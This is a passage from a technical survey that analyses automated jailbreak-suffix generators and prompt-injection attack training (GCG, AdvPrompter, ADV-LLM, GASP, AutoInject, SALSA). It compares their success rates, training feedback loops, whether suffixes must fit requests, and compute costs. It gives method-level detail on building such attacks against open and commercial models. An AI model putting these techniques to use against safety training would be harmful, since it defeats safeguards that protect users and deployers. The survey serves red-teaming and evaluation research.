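On Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter beat AutoDAN by only about three requests, and AutoDAN was well ahead with a single attempt. On Mistral-7B, GCG did slightly better than AdvPrompter. Against these two models, the generator is therefore about as successful as a set of universal suffixes, so the reasons to prefer it are its speed and readable output. Paulus and colleagues described their results as state of the art in the 2024 version of the paper and as "highly competitive" in the abstract they published at a conference in 2025. The later description fits the table better.

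AdvPrompter got Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with only about eight of the 104 requests. This may be because the search can choose only among tokens that the generator proposes. If no fluent continuation moves the target towards agreement, all the candidates are about equally bad. The generator then trains on suffixes that do not work, and its next proposals are no better.

The warm start supports this explanation. Before the alternation began, Paulus and colleagues ran their search against Vicuna-13B, an easier model to attack, for every training request and fitted the generator to the results. Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 7.7% to 46.1%, but did not change on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, where the cold start had not been a problem. The Vicuna-13B results probably helped by giving the search something to improve on, rather than being enough by themselves, because Llama-2-7B-Chat was the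 hardest target in the paper's transfer tests for attacks trained on Vicuna-13B.

AdvPrompter's lead over GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat is weak evidence that it is the better attack, because the GCG baseline was so low. Paulus and colleagues measured a 2.1% success rate for GCG with ten attempts. Against the same model, Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for one universal suffix, and Liao and Sun 39% for their best one. The three teams used different test requests and judges, but GCG's results still vary too widely to support a ranking. Even with a warm start, AdvPrompter reached about half of Zou and colleagues' figure.

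Readable suffix generators can score higher. *ProAdvPrompter* (Di et al., 2025) splits the training into two stages and adds a prompt template and a filter. It reports success rates of 99.68% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 97.12% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 chat model after ten attempts on AdvBench, roughly twice the rates of earlier work.

### A hand-written start

Another way to avoid the cold start is to make the search easier. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, argue that an ordinary pretrained model finds almost no working suffixes against Llama-2 or Llama-3 to learn from. Before training their generator, ADV-LLM, they replaced the usual target opening with one that resembles the way each target model answers harmless requests, and they began every suffix with a short handwritten instruction.

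On Llama-3-8B, the new opening lowered the average loss from 3.13 to 1.26, and the hand-written starting instruction lowered it further to 0.54. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the loss fell from 2.22 to 1.37 and then to 0.73. The first drop in each case is partly due to measuring the loss on a different opening, because a phrase that the model uses often is easier to elicit whether or not the model then complies. But the search still started from a much lower loss than in earlier work, and some of ADV-LLM's final success may be due to the hand-written instruction.

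The training loop resembles AdvPrompter's, but the loss has no readability term. The generator, which starts as a copy of the target model, extends a hand-written start token by token, and the search keeps the partial suffixes with the lowest loss. Once a suffix is long enough, Sun and colleagues submit it to the target and check the reply against a list of refusal phrases. If the reply contains none, they add the suffix to the training data. The generator then trains on the successful suffixes from all rounds so far. Sampling is less random in the next round, so the search concentrates on wordings that have already worked.

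Sun and colleagues compared ADV-LLM with AmpleGCG, using GPT-4 to judge whether each reply was both harmful and useful. AmpleGCG has no version for Llama-3.

| Generator and target | AdvBench, 1 suffix | AdvBench, 50 suffixes | MaliciousInstruct, 1 suffix | MaliciousInstruct, 50 suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 17% | 75% | 2% | 44% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 54% | 94% | 10% | 60% |
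| ADV-LLM, Llama-3-8B | 69% | 98% | 24% | 98% |

The AdvBench columns overstate how well ADV-LLM handles new requests, because Sun and colleagues trained it on the same 520 requests. MaliciousInstruct is a fairer test, and on it a single suffix succeeds against Llama-2-7B-Chat 10% of the time, compared with 54% on AdvBench. ADV-LLM still beats AmpleGCG there, though by only 16 points with 50 suffixes, and the comparison doesn't show how much of that lead comes from feedback and how much from the hand-written start.

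The success rate after each round is more informative about feedback. One round was often enough against Vicuna-7B, but success against Llama-2 and Llama-3 kept rising with further rounds. The starting text is the same in every round, so it cannot explain the rise. The training set grows with each round, which could explain part of it. However, Kumar and colleagues found that a hundred times more data from a finished record raised a pretrained generator's success by only three points. If the same holds here, the later rounds helped mainly because their suffixes were better.

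### Feedback from replies alone

AdvPrompter and ADV-LLM both need the target's output probabilities, which most commercial chatbots withhold. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) uses a training loop that needs only the text of the target's replies.

Basani and Zhang also use a form of warm start. A separate language model without safety training wrote several suffixes for each AdvBench request, and they trained their generator on part of this collection. The suffixes did not come from a search and were not selected for success, so the generator learns from them roughly what such text looks like but nothing about a particular target.

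For each further request, the generator writes a pool of suffixes, and latent Bayesian optimization selects which of them to try. This method represents each suffix as a vector taken from the generator's internal activations, so that similar suffixes lie close together. After a few trials, a statistical model (a Gaussian process) predicts the score of every untried suffix from the scores of its neighbours and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The method then tries a suffix whose predicted score is high or very uncertain, updates the model with the result, and repeats until no suffix looks promising.

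The scores come from GASPEval, a second language model that reads the target's reply and rates it from 0 to 2 on 21 questions about kinds of harmful content. Unlike the loss on a target opening, the score depends on the whole reply, so a reply that begins with agreement and then says nothing harmful should score badly.

GASP's search can return only suffixes that the generator has already written. Basani and Zhang describe the method as a search of a continuous space, but it converts each point the optimizer picks to the nearest suffix in the pool. At best, the search finds the strongest suffix in the pool, and it should do so with fewer queries than trying them all. AdvPrompter's search chooses at every token, so it can assemble suffixes that the generator would almost never write in one go.

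The fitting step makes up for some of this by also using the failures. Basani and Zhang rank the suffixes they tried for each request, take the best as the preferred suffix $q_+$ and a weaker one as $q_-$, and train the generator with odds-ratio preference optimization:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(q_+\mid x) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{OR}}(x,q_+,q_-)\big]$$

The first term is the regression on a good suffix, and here $\lambda$ weights the second term. The loss $\ell_{\text{OR}}$ falls as the generator's odds of writing $q_+$ rise relative to its odds of writing $q_-$. In Basani and Zhang's ablations, this preference training did better than plain regression, and a generator without either the search or the preference training was much weaker against Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B.

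A comparison of GASP with a warm-started AdvPrompter used 100 new requests and allowed ten attempts at each. One of the three judges was StrongREJECT, a published evaluator that uses a language model to score replies.

| Judge (ASR@10) | GASP, Llama-2-7B | AdvPrompter, Llama-2-7B | GASP, Llama-3-8B | AdvPrompter, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 0% | 6% | 1% | 7% |
| StrongREJECT | 31% | 4% | 34% | 8% |
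| GASPEval | 64% | 7% | 71% | 5% |

GASP was trained to raise its GASPEval scores, so the 64% and 71% are the least trustworthy figures in the table. When measured with StrongREJECT, which was not used in training, GASP's success rate is roughly half as high but still well above AdvPrompter's.

That lead may be specific to this set of requests, which Basani and Zhang assembled themselves. On HarmBench, whose requests also come from outside the training data, GASP scored 38% against Llama-2-7B and AdvPrompter 39%, even with GASPEval as the judge. On AdvBench, GASP led 63% to 51%. The strongest argument for GASP is therefore that it requires little access to the target model. Basani and Zhang report success rates of 47% against GPT-4o (2024) and 59% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), both commercial models, at a total cost of five dollars.

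### Reinforcement learning without a separate search

AdvPrompter resembles reinforcement learning because it has a replay buffer and a policy. Paulus and colleagues tested whether the search was needed by training the generator with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for training chatbots on human preferences. The generator wrote a complete suffix and received a higher reward when the loss on the target opening was lower, and PPO updated the generator's parameters accordingly.

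With Vicuna-7B as the target, this worked on a single request, where the loss fell and the generator found a successful suffix. On the full training set, the loss fell far less than with the alternating method, and the success rate did not improve. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible tokens at each step (earlier work on prompts had restricted the choice to between 50 and 200) and to sparse rewards, since few suffixes succeed.

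The second reason does not quite fit their setup, because the reward was a continuous number that differed for every suffix, successful or not. A likelier difficulty is that PPO receives one reward for a whole suffix and must infer which tokens earned it, whereas AdvPrompter's search compares alternatives at each position. The experiment also tested only one implementation, which could solve one request but could not learn a rule for many, as amortization requires.

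Rewards are sparse in prompt injection, a related attack on AI agents. The attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent reads while working for somebody else, such as an email, and succeeds only if the agent carries out a specific action with the right details. An agreeable opening to the agent's reply does not count as success, so the loss that GCG minimizes is a poor guide. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write suffixes for such instructions, a method they call AutoInject.

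Their training algorithm samples a group of $K$ suffixes for the same task and compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

Suffixes with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ become more likely and the others less so. When all $K$ suffixes fail, every reward and every difference from the mean is zero, so the generator learns nothing. Since most early suffixes fail, training would hardly get started.

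Chen and colleagues therefore add a reward that gives different scores to different failed suffixes. Another language model compares each new suffix with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective. Because this model is not the target, it can only guess how the target will respond, but its guesses need to be right only somewhat more often than chance to guide the generator. Chen and colleagues adjust the weight of this reward during training so that it does not outweigh real successes once they occur.

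AgentDojo is a benchmark that uses a program to check whether the agent carried out the injected instruction. On this benchmark, AutoInject succeeded in 58.0% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best hand-written template. Against GPT-5-nano, the rates were 11.5% and 1.6%. In these tests, the attacker also learns whether the agent completed the user's own task, which few real attackers would know.

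AutoInject is in one respect closer to GCG than to AmpleGCG, because its training is itself the search. Chen and colleagues train the generator separately for each pair of user task and injected instruction, and stop when it succeeds or uses up its queries. This training saves no later work unless the resulting suffixes also work elsewhere, as some did.

RL-Hammer (Wen and colleagues, 2025) does amortize, since it trains one policy on a set of tasks and applies it to others. As Chen and colleagues describe it, RL-Hammer handles sparse rewards by adding a weaker model to the environment during training, so that some early attempts succeed. AdvPrompter's warm start on Vicuna-13B uses much the same idea. Chen and colleagues object that an attacker can rarely alter the target's environment in this way, and report that AutoInject remains competitive with far fewer queries.

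### What feedback costs

The record of a finished search can train any number of generators without further queries to the target. A feedback loop needs access to the target throughout training, and a new target requires a new run. The loop also ties the generator to its target, because the search keeps whatever works there. Rajput and Subramanyam instead use a finished record that pools suffixes found against models from several families, so that suffixes that exploit one model's safety training make up a smaller share of the data. A feedback loop could also use several targets, but it would have to test every candidate on each one.

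A judge's errors do more damage in a loop. A faulty judge lets a fixed number of bad examples into a finished record, but in a loop the generator learns to write more of the suffixes that the judge wrongly accepts, and the next search starts from those. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their list of refusal phrases lets suffixes that do not work into the training data. The gap between 31% and 64% for GASP on Llama-2-7B would be expected if its generator had partly learned to satisfy GASPEval, although it could also arise because one of the two judges is stricter.

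Alternating between search and training can also make the suffixes less varied. For example, two kinds of suffix might work equally well, but kind A always has a slightly lower loss than kind B. If the generator writes kind A 10% of the time and the search returns the suffix with the lowest loss out of ten samples, the search returns kind A whenever at least one sample is of that kind. This happens in $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, of cases. If the generator then learns to write A and B in these new proportions, the next search returns kind A more than 99.99% of the time, so kind B almost disappears after two rounds.

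The published methods counter this tendency to different degrees. AdvPrompter's buffer and ADV-LLM's accumulated training set both retain earlier successful suffixes for further training. But ADV-LLM also reduces the randomness of its sampling from round to round, and all its training suffixes for a given target begin with the same hand-written text. GASP's preference training strengthens the tendency most, because it lowers the probability of the runner-up suffix even if that suffix would have worked on another request. Paulus and colleagues print sample outputs for Mistral-7B in which three suffixes for the same request begin with the same eleven words, though a few examples don't show how common this is.

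Better evidence comes from generators trained by reinforcement learning to write whole attack prompts. *Active Attacks* (2025) found that REINFORCE, one of the simplest such methods, collapsed severely onto a few prompts. PPO with a novelty bonus did somewhat better but still ended up with prompts from a single category of harm. Because these generators choose their own subject, they lose variety by settling on one. A suffix generator gets its subject from the request, so it would instead lose variety by writing similar suffixes for different requests.

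*Active Attacks* reports the same convergence in generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which are supposed to prevent it. A GFlowNet learns to write each text with a probability proportional to its reward, so two equally good attacks should stay equally common. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) likewise reports attacks that have high success rates in Turkish and English but are very similar to one another. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) write that unstable rewards speed up this convergence and that a generator can also get stuck producing gibberish. Their version compares attacks in pairs, ignores comparisons whose result could be due to noise in the reward, and adds a term that keeps the text fluent. They report more stable training and more varied attacks.

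## Whether a suffix has to fit the request

AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter both take the request as input, and their developers credit this for part of the generators' success. Liao and Sun describe AmpleGCG's suffixes as customized for each request. Paulus and colleagues argue that adapting to the request makes a generator's attacks more natural and more successful. Rajput and Subramanyam doubt that a suffix has to fit the request. Their generator, SALSA, never receives the request, yet it succeeds on nearly every request in their tests on open models.

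AdvPrompter's loss includes the probability of the suffix given the request, so a suffix that takes up the request's subject scores better whether or not it works better. The training objective therefore makes readable suffixes fit the request to some extent. The dispute is about whether a more natural suffix is also more successful.

A simple model makes the disagreement precise. Let $s(x,q)$ be the probability that suffix $q$ makes the target model comply with request $x$, and split its log-odds into three parts:

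$$\log\frac{s(x,q)}{1-s(x,q)} = a_q + b_x + c_{x,q}$$

Here $a_q$ is the general strength of the suffix, $b_x$ is how easily the target model complies with the request, and $c_{x,q}$ is how well the suffix fits the request. If $c$ were always zero, the same suffix would be best for every request, and giving the generator the request would not help. It helps only if $c$ is sizeable and the generator can predict it from the request's wording.

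### A generator without the request

SALSA is a variational autoencoder for suffixes. Its encoder $e_\phi$ takes a suffix and returns a normal distribution over compressed descriptions $z$, each a list of numbers. Its decoder $p_\theta$ takes one such description and writes a suffix token by token. Rajput and Subramanyam train the two networks together to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\in D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim e_\phi(z\mid q)}\log p_\theta(q\mid z)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(e_\phi(z\mid q)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big],$$

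where $D$ is now the set of training suffixes.

The first term is the log-probability that the decoder rebuilds a suffix from its description. With this term alone, the encoder could place suffixes far apart in the space, and the decoder would not learn to decode the points between them. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, prevents this by penalizing how far each suffix's description is from the same standard normal distribution. An attacker can then discard the encoder, draw a random $z$ from that distribution and use the decoder to turn it into a suffix.

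The weight $\beta$ balances the two terms. If the pull is too strong, every suffix gets the same description, so $z$ carries no information and the decoder becomes an ordinary small language model of suffixes. That model could still be used to test whether a suffix has to fit the request, because the objective does not include the request $x$.

Each of the 1,686 training suffixes comes from a GCG search aimed at one request. The source model was Gemma-2-2B for 1,274 of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B for 299 and Llama-3.1-8B for 113. Rajput and Subramanyam call the suffixes successful, but the set probably contains many weak ones, because the selection they describe removes only starting strings and duplicates. The public data they used include harmfulness scores that they could have filtered by.

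With 100 suffixes per request, SALSA came within three points of AmpleGCG-Plus on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and both generators succeeded on every AdvBench test request against Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. SALSA also reached 100% on three newer open models, the largest being Olmo-3.1-32B. On MaliciousInstruct, it scored 85% against Llama-2-13B-Chat under one judge and 97% under another. Rajput and Subramanyam give no MaliciousInstruct score for AmpleGCG-Plus, although a generator that is given the request might be expected to do better on new kinds of request like these.

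Scores from 100 attempts per request are poor evidence that the request is useless to a generator, because generators with different success rates per attempt can score almost the same. If every request were equally vulnerable, 100 independent attempts at SALSA's single-suffix rate of 5% would succeed on $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, of requests. A generator that used the request to double its success rate per attempt would succeed on 99.997%, a difference too small to detect in a test with 100 requests.

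The comparison with AmpleGCG-Plus also involves several differences at once. The two generators have different architectures, only AmpleGCG-Plus starts from a pretrained language model, and its training suffixes came from Llama-2-13B-Chat itself, while SALSA's came from other models. Any of these differences could produce or hide a three-point gap. For the targets with 100% success, Rajput and Subramanyam also do not report, as a control, how often those models comply with the bare request, or with a request followed by any of 100 random strings.

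### A bound that rules out almost nothing

Rajput and Subramanyam also offer a mathematical reason why a generator should inherit the success of its training suffixes. Let $J(q)$ be the share of requests on which suffix $q$ succeeds, and let $\mathrm{Succ}(p)$ be the average of $J$ over suffixes drawn from a distribution $p$. Write $p_D$ for the distribution that picks each training suffix with equal probability. Their proposition is

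$$\big|\mathrm{Succ}(p_\theta)-\mathrm{Succ}(p_D)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(p_\theta,p_D) = \tfrac12\sum_q \big|p_\theta(q)-p_D(q)\big|.$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Since $J$ lies between 0 and 1, moving probability from some suffixes to others changes the average success by at most the amount moved. The proposition therefore holds for any two distributions.

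The trouble is the size of the distance. Suppose the training list has four suffixes, each with probability 25%. The generator writes each of them 1% of the time and spends the other 96% on new strings. The distance is

$$\tfrac12\big(4\times|0.01-0.25| + 0.96\big) = 0.96.$$

If the four training suffixes succeed on 10% of requests on average, the generator's success rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 100% under the proposition. A generator that reproduces training suffixes with total probability $m$ is at a distance of at least $1-m$ from the list, so the bound is informative only for a generator that mostly copies.

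Rajput and Subramanyam argue that SALSA's strength is that it writes effective suffixes that are not in its training list. The more often it does so, the less their proposition guarantees. They reasonably offer the proposition as an intuition in the main text, but they call it a theoretical guarantee in an appendix.

Under total variation, two strings are either identical or entirely different, so a training suffix with one altered token counts as new. A more useful bound would need both a distance that is small for near copies and evidence that near copies succeed about as often as the originals. That evidence may be hard to get, since changing one token can ruin a suffix. Another option is to compare the generator with the unknown distribution that GCG's suffixes come from, instead of with the list. That distance might be small, but 1,686 strings are too few to establish it.

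The proposition also concerns a single attempt, while the reported results allow 100. A distance of $\delta$ gives a bound of $1-(1-\delta)^k$ for at least one success in $k$ independent attempts. A generator at a distance of 0.01 from its training list could therefore differ from it by up to 63 percentage points at 100 attempts. Because $J$ averages over requests, the proposition does not address whether a generator that is given the request would do better.

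### A pool of universal suffixes as the rival

With 257 attempts per request, AmpleGCG broke 99% of the test requests, while the pool of saved universal suffixes broke 94%. The gap was wider on the hard requests. These results might suggest that fitting a suffix to its request helps.

Liao and Sun also counted how many different suffixes worked on each request, but by this count the universal suffixes did better. About 30 of the 257 universal suffixes worked on an average request that the pool could break. For AmpleGCG the number was about 12 of 257. Per attempt, the universal suffixes therefore succeeded about 11% of the time and AmpleGCG's about 5%. When AmpleGCG wrote only 50 suffixes per request, the share that worked was still below 9%. The count includes only distinct suffixes, so repeated outputs would lower AmpleGCG's number, but they would have to be very common to explain the difference.

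Each AmpleGCG attempt succeeds less often than a fixed string does, but together the attempts succeed on a few more requests. Suffixes fitted closely to the request would probably succeed more often per attempt, whereas a more varied set of suffixes would produce the observed pattern. The suffixes in the universal pool come from a single search, so they resemble each other and tend to fail on the same requests. AmpleGCG's variety could come from conditioning on the request, from random sampling, or from both.

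The count does not rule out fit, however. The universal search chose its suffixes for their effect on 25 requests at once, while AmpleGCG learned from suffixes that were each known to work on only one. The pool may therefore have a higher $a_q$, which could hide a real contribution from $c_{x,q}$. A pool from several universal searches, cut to the same size, would show whether variety alone closes the gap.

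Paulus and colleagues also credit adaptation to the request for AdvPrompter's success against models it was not trained on. But they compare a trained generator with universal suffixes from GCG and AutoDAN, which differ from it in search method, readability and use of the request all at once. Testing a version of AdvPrompter that never received the request would have isolated the effect of using it.

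### Searching for the wrong request

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, tested fit in suffixes that come straight from a search. They ran GCG once for each of 50 AdvBench requests and then tried every suffix on every request. With $J(x_i,q_j)=1$ when the suffix found for request $j$ succeeds on request $i$, two averages are of interest:

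$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{own}}=\frac1N\sum_i J(x_i,q_i) \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac1{N^2}\sum_i\sum_j J(x_i,q_j)$$

Huang and colleagues found that an attacker did better on average with a suffix found for another, randomly chosen request than with the suffix found for the request at hand. If searches produced suffixes that fit their requests, a request's own suffix would do better. The average for a request's own suffix rests on only 50 cases per model, so a small deficit could be chance, but the result makes a large advantage for that suffix unlikely.

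The best of the 50 suffixes did far better than either average. The table compares it with each request's own suffix when the source and target models are the same.

| Target model | Each request's own suffix | Best single suffix on all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 34% | 88% |
| Llama-3 | 2% | 18% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 22% | 82% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 20% | 92% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 54% | 80% |

Huang and colleagues picked the best suffix by its score on these same 50 requests, so that score is somewhat inflated. Luck in the selection could hardly explain the gap between 34% and 88%, though, and they also report strong results on new requests. Fewer than 10% of suffixes were this universal. Some of the best had failed on the request that GCG had optimized them for.

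These results contradict the earlier belief that a suffix must be optimized on many requests to become universal. Huang and colleagues propose three reasons. First, GCG's results are far from optimal and vary a lot by chance, so picking the best of 50 takes advantage of lucky runs. Repeating the searches from ten random starting points confirmed this variation. Second, some requests yielded significantly stronger suffixes than others, even after averaging over those ten runs. Third, the loss on the target opening may be so poorly shaped that aiming directly at a request leads the search to a bad solution.

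They have partial support for the third reason. They added a loss term that penalizes activity along a direction inside the model associated with refusal, and replaced the standard target opening with one the model itself had produced while this direction was suppressed. On Llama-3, the success rate of suffixes on the requests they were made for rose from 2% to 58%.

AmpleGCG's training suffixes also come from searches on single requests, so a suffix may be paired with a request only because GCG happened to find it while searching on that request. However, the experiment shows only that GCG does not find well-fitted suffixes, and better ones may exist.

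### Why some suffixes work on many requests

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) measured how much universality varies between suffixes and examined the model's internals to find out why. They collected about 1,200 GCG suffixes against Gemma-2-2B, each from a search on one request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. SALSA's training suffixes come from this dataset.

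Their explanation concerns the few template tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. Language models use a mechanism called attention to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the attention from the suffix to these template tokens. Almost every attack then failed, while blocking the suffix's other connections only occasionally stopped one. They also copied the attention results at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed attempts at the same requests, and most of those attempts then succeeded.

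They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the last template token. If $y_i$ is the vector that token $i$ contributes through attention in a given layer, and $Y$ is the sum of all these vectors, the dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\big\langle \sum_{i\in T} y_i,\; Y\big\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

The dominance values for all parts of the prompt sum to 1. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including hand-written jailbreaks, and the request's contribution fell to almost nothing. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

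More universal suffixes hijacked the model more strongly. In the most informative layer, the rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.62 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The relation also appeared among attempts that the model had refused, so dominance is not merely a by-product of a successful attack. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in rank and leaves most of it unexplained.

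Two interventions suggest that the link is causal. Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG's loss to encourage hijacking, while still searching on one request at a time. The average suffix then succeeded on 21% of requests instead of 11% for Gemma-2-2B, 9% instead of 2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 39% instead of 35% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They also weakened the strongest attention links from the user's message to the template tokens. This reduced success on a prepared set of attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, and lowered the models' scores on ordinary tasks by about two points at most.

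Hijacking would explain why it matters so little whether a suffix fits the request. If the suffix drowns out the request at the point where the model starts its reply, the request's content can hardly affect whether the model refuses. But a useful attack also needs a reply about the right subject, so information about the request has to reach the reply another way, probably through the reply's own tokens attending directly to the request.

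In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a universal GCG suffix made Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters agree to requests and then write about unrelated things such as fitness tips. Their replies to the training requests had average harmfulness scores of 0.05 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perhaps the suffix suppressed the request too thoroughly, though nobody measured its dominance. If so, a suffix may have to fit the request on larger models, if only enough to keep the reply on topic.

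The same experiment gave a different result on Llama-3.1-8B. The suffix scored 0.29 on the 25 requests used to find it and 0.28 on the held-out ones, so it shows no sign of fitting the requests it was optimized on.

### What an ablation would need

The most direct experiment would train the same generator twice on the same suffixes, once with the matching request as input and once with the request left blank. The architecture, pretraining, source models and sampling method would stay the same. SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus differ in each of these, so comparing them cannot replace this experiment.

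A cheaper test needs no new training. One gives a trained generator request $x'$, appends the resulting suffix to a different request $x$, and measures how much success falls:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[s(x,q_\theta(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\neq x'}\big[s(x,q_\theta(x'))\big]$$

Huang and colleagues made this comparison for GCG, and it can be applied to a generator too. If $\Delta$ is near zero, the generator is not benefiting from any fit between suffix and request. Swapping requests within one category of harm and then across categories would also test Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis that a generator matches kinds of request with kinds of suffix. The test suits gibberish suffixes better than readable ones. A readable suffix that mentions the subject of $x'$ may change what the user is asking for, and success would then fall for a reason unrelated to refusal.

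Both experiments need a strong baseline, a fixed list of $k$ suffixes chosen on a separate set of requests so that at least one suffix works for as many of those requests as possible. If a generator can't beat the best fixed list of the same length, conditioning on the request gives it no practical advantage, however much its output varies between requests.

Success after one or a few attempts, or the share of all attempts that succeed, would be a more informative measure than success after 100 attempts, which leaves little room for a difference between fitted and universal suffixes. Detecting a true difference between 94% and 99% with 80% power would take about 208 requests in each of two independent groups, roughly twice as many as in the published tests. The judge would also have to check that each reply answers the request, or off-topic agreement would count in favour of universal suffixes.

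The data that Ben-Tov and colleagues published could already partly answer this question. They cover nearly 900,000 pairs of suffix and request on Gemma-2-2B, enough to estimate $a_q$ and $b_x$ and to see how much of the remaining variation the request's subject or wording predicts. If subject and wording predict very little, giving a generator the request would improve its suffixes very little on that model, at least for suffixes of the kind that GCG finds.

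## What the speed figures count

The best-known speed figures cover only the time the generator takes to write suffixes. Attacking with a generator also requires gathering the training suffixes, training the generator, and running every attempt on the target model and judging the reply.

### The published times

Liao and Sun timed AmpleGCG on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor (GPU). Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, AmpleGCG wrote 200 suffixes for each of 100 test requests in 6 minutes, or about 4 seconds per request. Per-prompt GCG took 122 hours for the same requests, or 73 minutes each, and a universal search took 6 hours in total. Against Vicuna-7B, AmpleGCG took 5 minutes, per-prompt GCG took 34 hours and the universal search took 3 hours.

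| Generator | Suffixes per request | Time per request | Per-prompt GCG in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | 200 | about 4 s | 73 min |
| AdvPrompter | 1 | 1–2 s | about 20 min |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | 100 | 3.46 s | 6.1 min |
| SALSA | 100 | 0.041 s | 6.1 min |

The AdvPrompter times come from Paulus and colleagues and are averages over all their target models. They describe the generator as about 800 times faster than earlier methods. The last two rows come from Rajput and Subramanyam, who timed both generators and GCG, which took 366.85 seconds, with Llama-2-13B-Chat as the target but do not name the hardware.

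These times cover different numbers of suffixes. AdvPrompter's 1 to 2 seconds is for one suffix, while the other generators produce many at once, which reduces the time per suffix. SALSA takes 0.008 seconds for one suffix and 0.041 seconds for 100, a roughly twentyfold reduction per suffix.

The GCG times differ even more. Liao and Sun's searches took twelve times as long as Rajput and Subramanyam's, even though they targeted a model about half the size. A ratio such as "800 times faster" therefore depends heavily on how long each team let GCG run.

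### What the times leave out

Liao and Sun's results show that their times exclude running the suffixes on the target. They list 122 hours both for GCG's single best suffix and for the full set of about 192,000 candidates per request. Testing the full set means collecting some 19 million replies, which would have taken far longer than collecting the 100 needed to test the single best suffix.

| Generator | Gathering suffixes | Training | Writing suffixes | Running and judging attempts |
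|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | 445 searches, no total time | four GPUs, no time | timed | not timed |
| AdvPrompter | part of training | 16 h 12 min on two A100s | timed | not timed in use |
| SALSA | reused another team's suffixes | not timed | timed | not timed |

AdvPrompter's training time is for targets with 7 billion parameters. For targets with 13 billion, it was 20 hours and 4 minutes.

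*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) offers a way to compare the missing costs, by counting arithmetic operations instead of seconds. It puts the cost of one GCG step at

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128+3)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J.$$

Here $N_M$ and $N_J$ are the numbers of parameters in the target and the judge, and running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The first term covers evaluating 128 candidate suffixes and computing a gradient, which takes as much computation as evaluating three more candidates. Each evaluation processes a request and suffix of $L_{\text{opt}}$ tokens. The other terms cover generating a reply of $L_{\text{gen}}$ tokens and running the judge on $L_J$ tokens.

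The same count applies to a generator. AmpleGCG and Llama-2-7B-Chat are the same size, so a 100-token reply, the longest that Liao and Sun allowed, takes five times as much computation as a 20-token suffix. For 200 attempts, writing the suffixes would account for about a sixth of the computation, or less if the judge's computation is included. This estimate is rough because some replies are shorter and the number of operations does not translate directly into seconds.

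Making the generator faster therefore has little effect on how long a whole attack takes. SALSA saves 3.4 seconds per request compared with AmpleGCG-Plus. If each of the 100 attempts took one second to run and judge, the total would fall from 103.5 to 100 seconds, or by about 3%. Paulus and colleagues call the extra time needed to evaluate ten AdvPrompter attempts instead of one "negligible". That is fair for writing the suffixes, but the target still has to produce ten replies.

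The cost of replies from commercial models limited the experiments. Kumar and colleagues halved their test set to 50 requests, as Liao and Sun had done, because a single request could take hundreds of paid calls. Rajput and Subramanyam did not repeat their tests on commercial models with other random seeds because each repeat would have required 10,000 more paid replies.

### How many requests repay the training

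If $C_{\text{gather}}$ and $C_{\text{train}}$ are the one-time costs, and $c_{\text{search}}$ and $c_{\text{write}}$ are the costs per request of searching and of writing suffixes, the number of requests at which a generator breaks even is

$$n^\star = \frac{C_{\text{gather}} + C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{search}} - c_{\text{write}}}.$$

A convenient unit is the GPU-hour, one GPU working for one hour. AdvPrompter's training on two GPUs for 16 hours and 12 minutes comes to 32.4 GPU-hours, including the searches that supply its examples. Paulus and colleagues report 20.6 to 22.9 minutes for a per-prompt search. If the shorter search uses one GPU, it costs 0.343 GPU-hours, and writing one suffix costs almost nothing:

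$$n^\star \approx \frac{32.4}{0.343} \approx 94.$$

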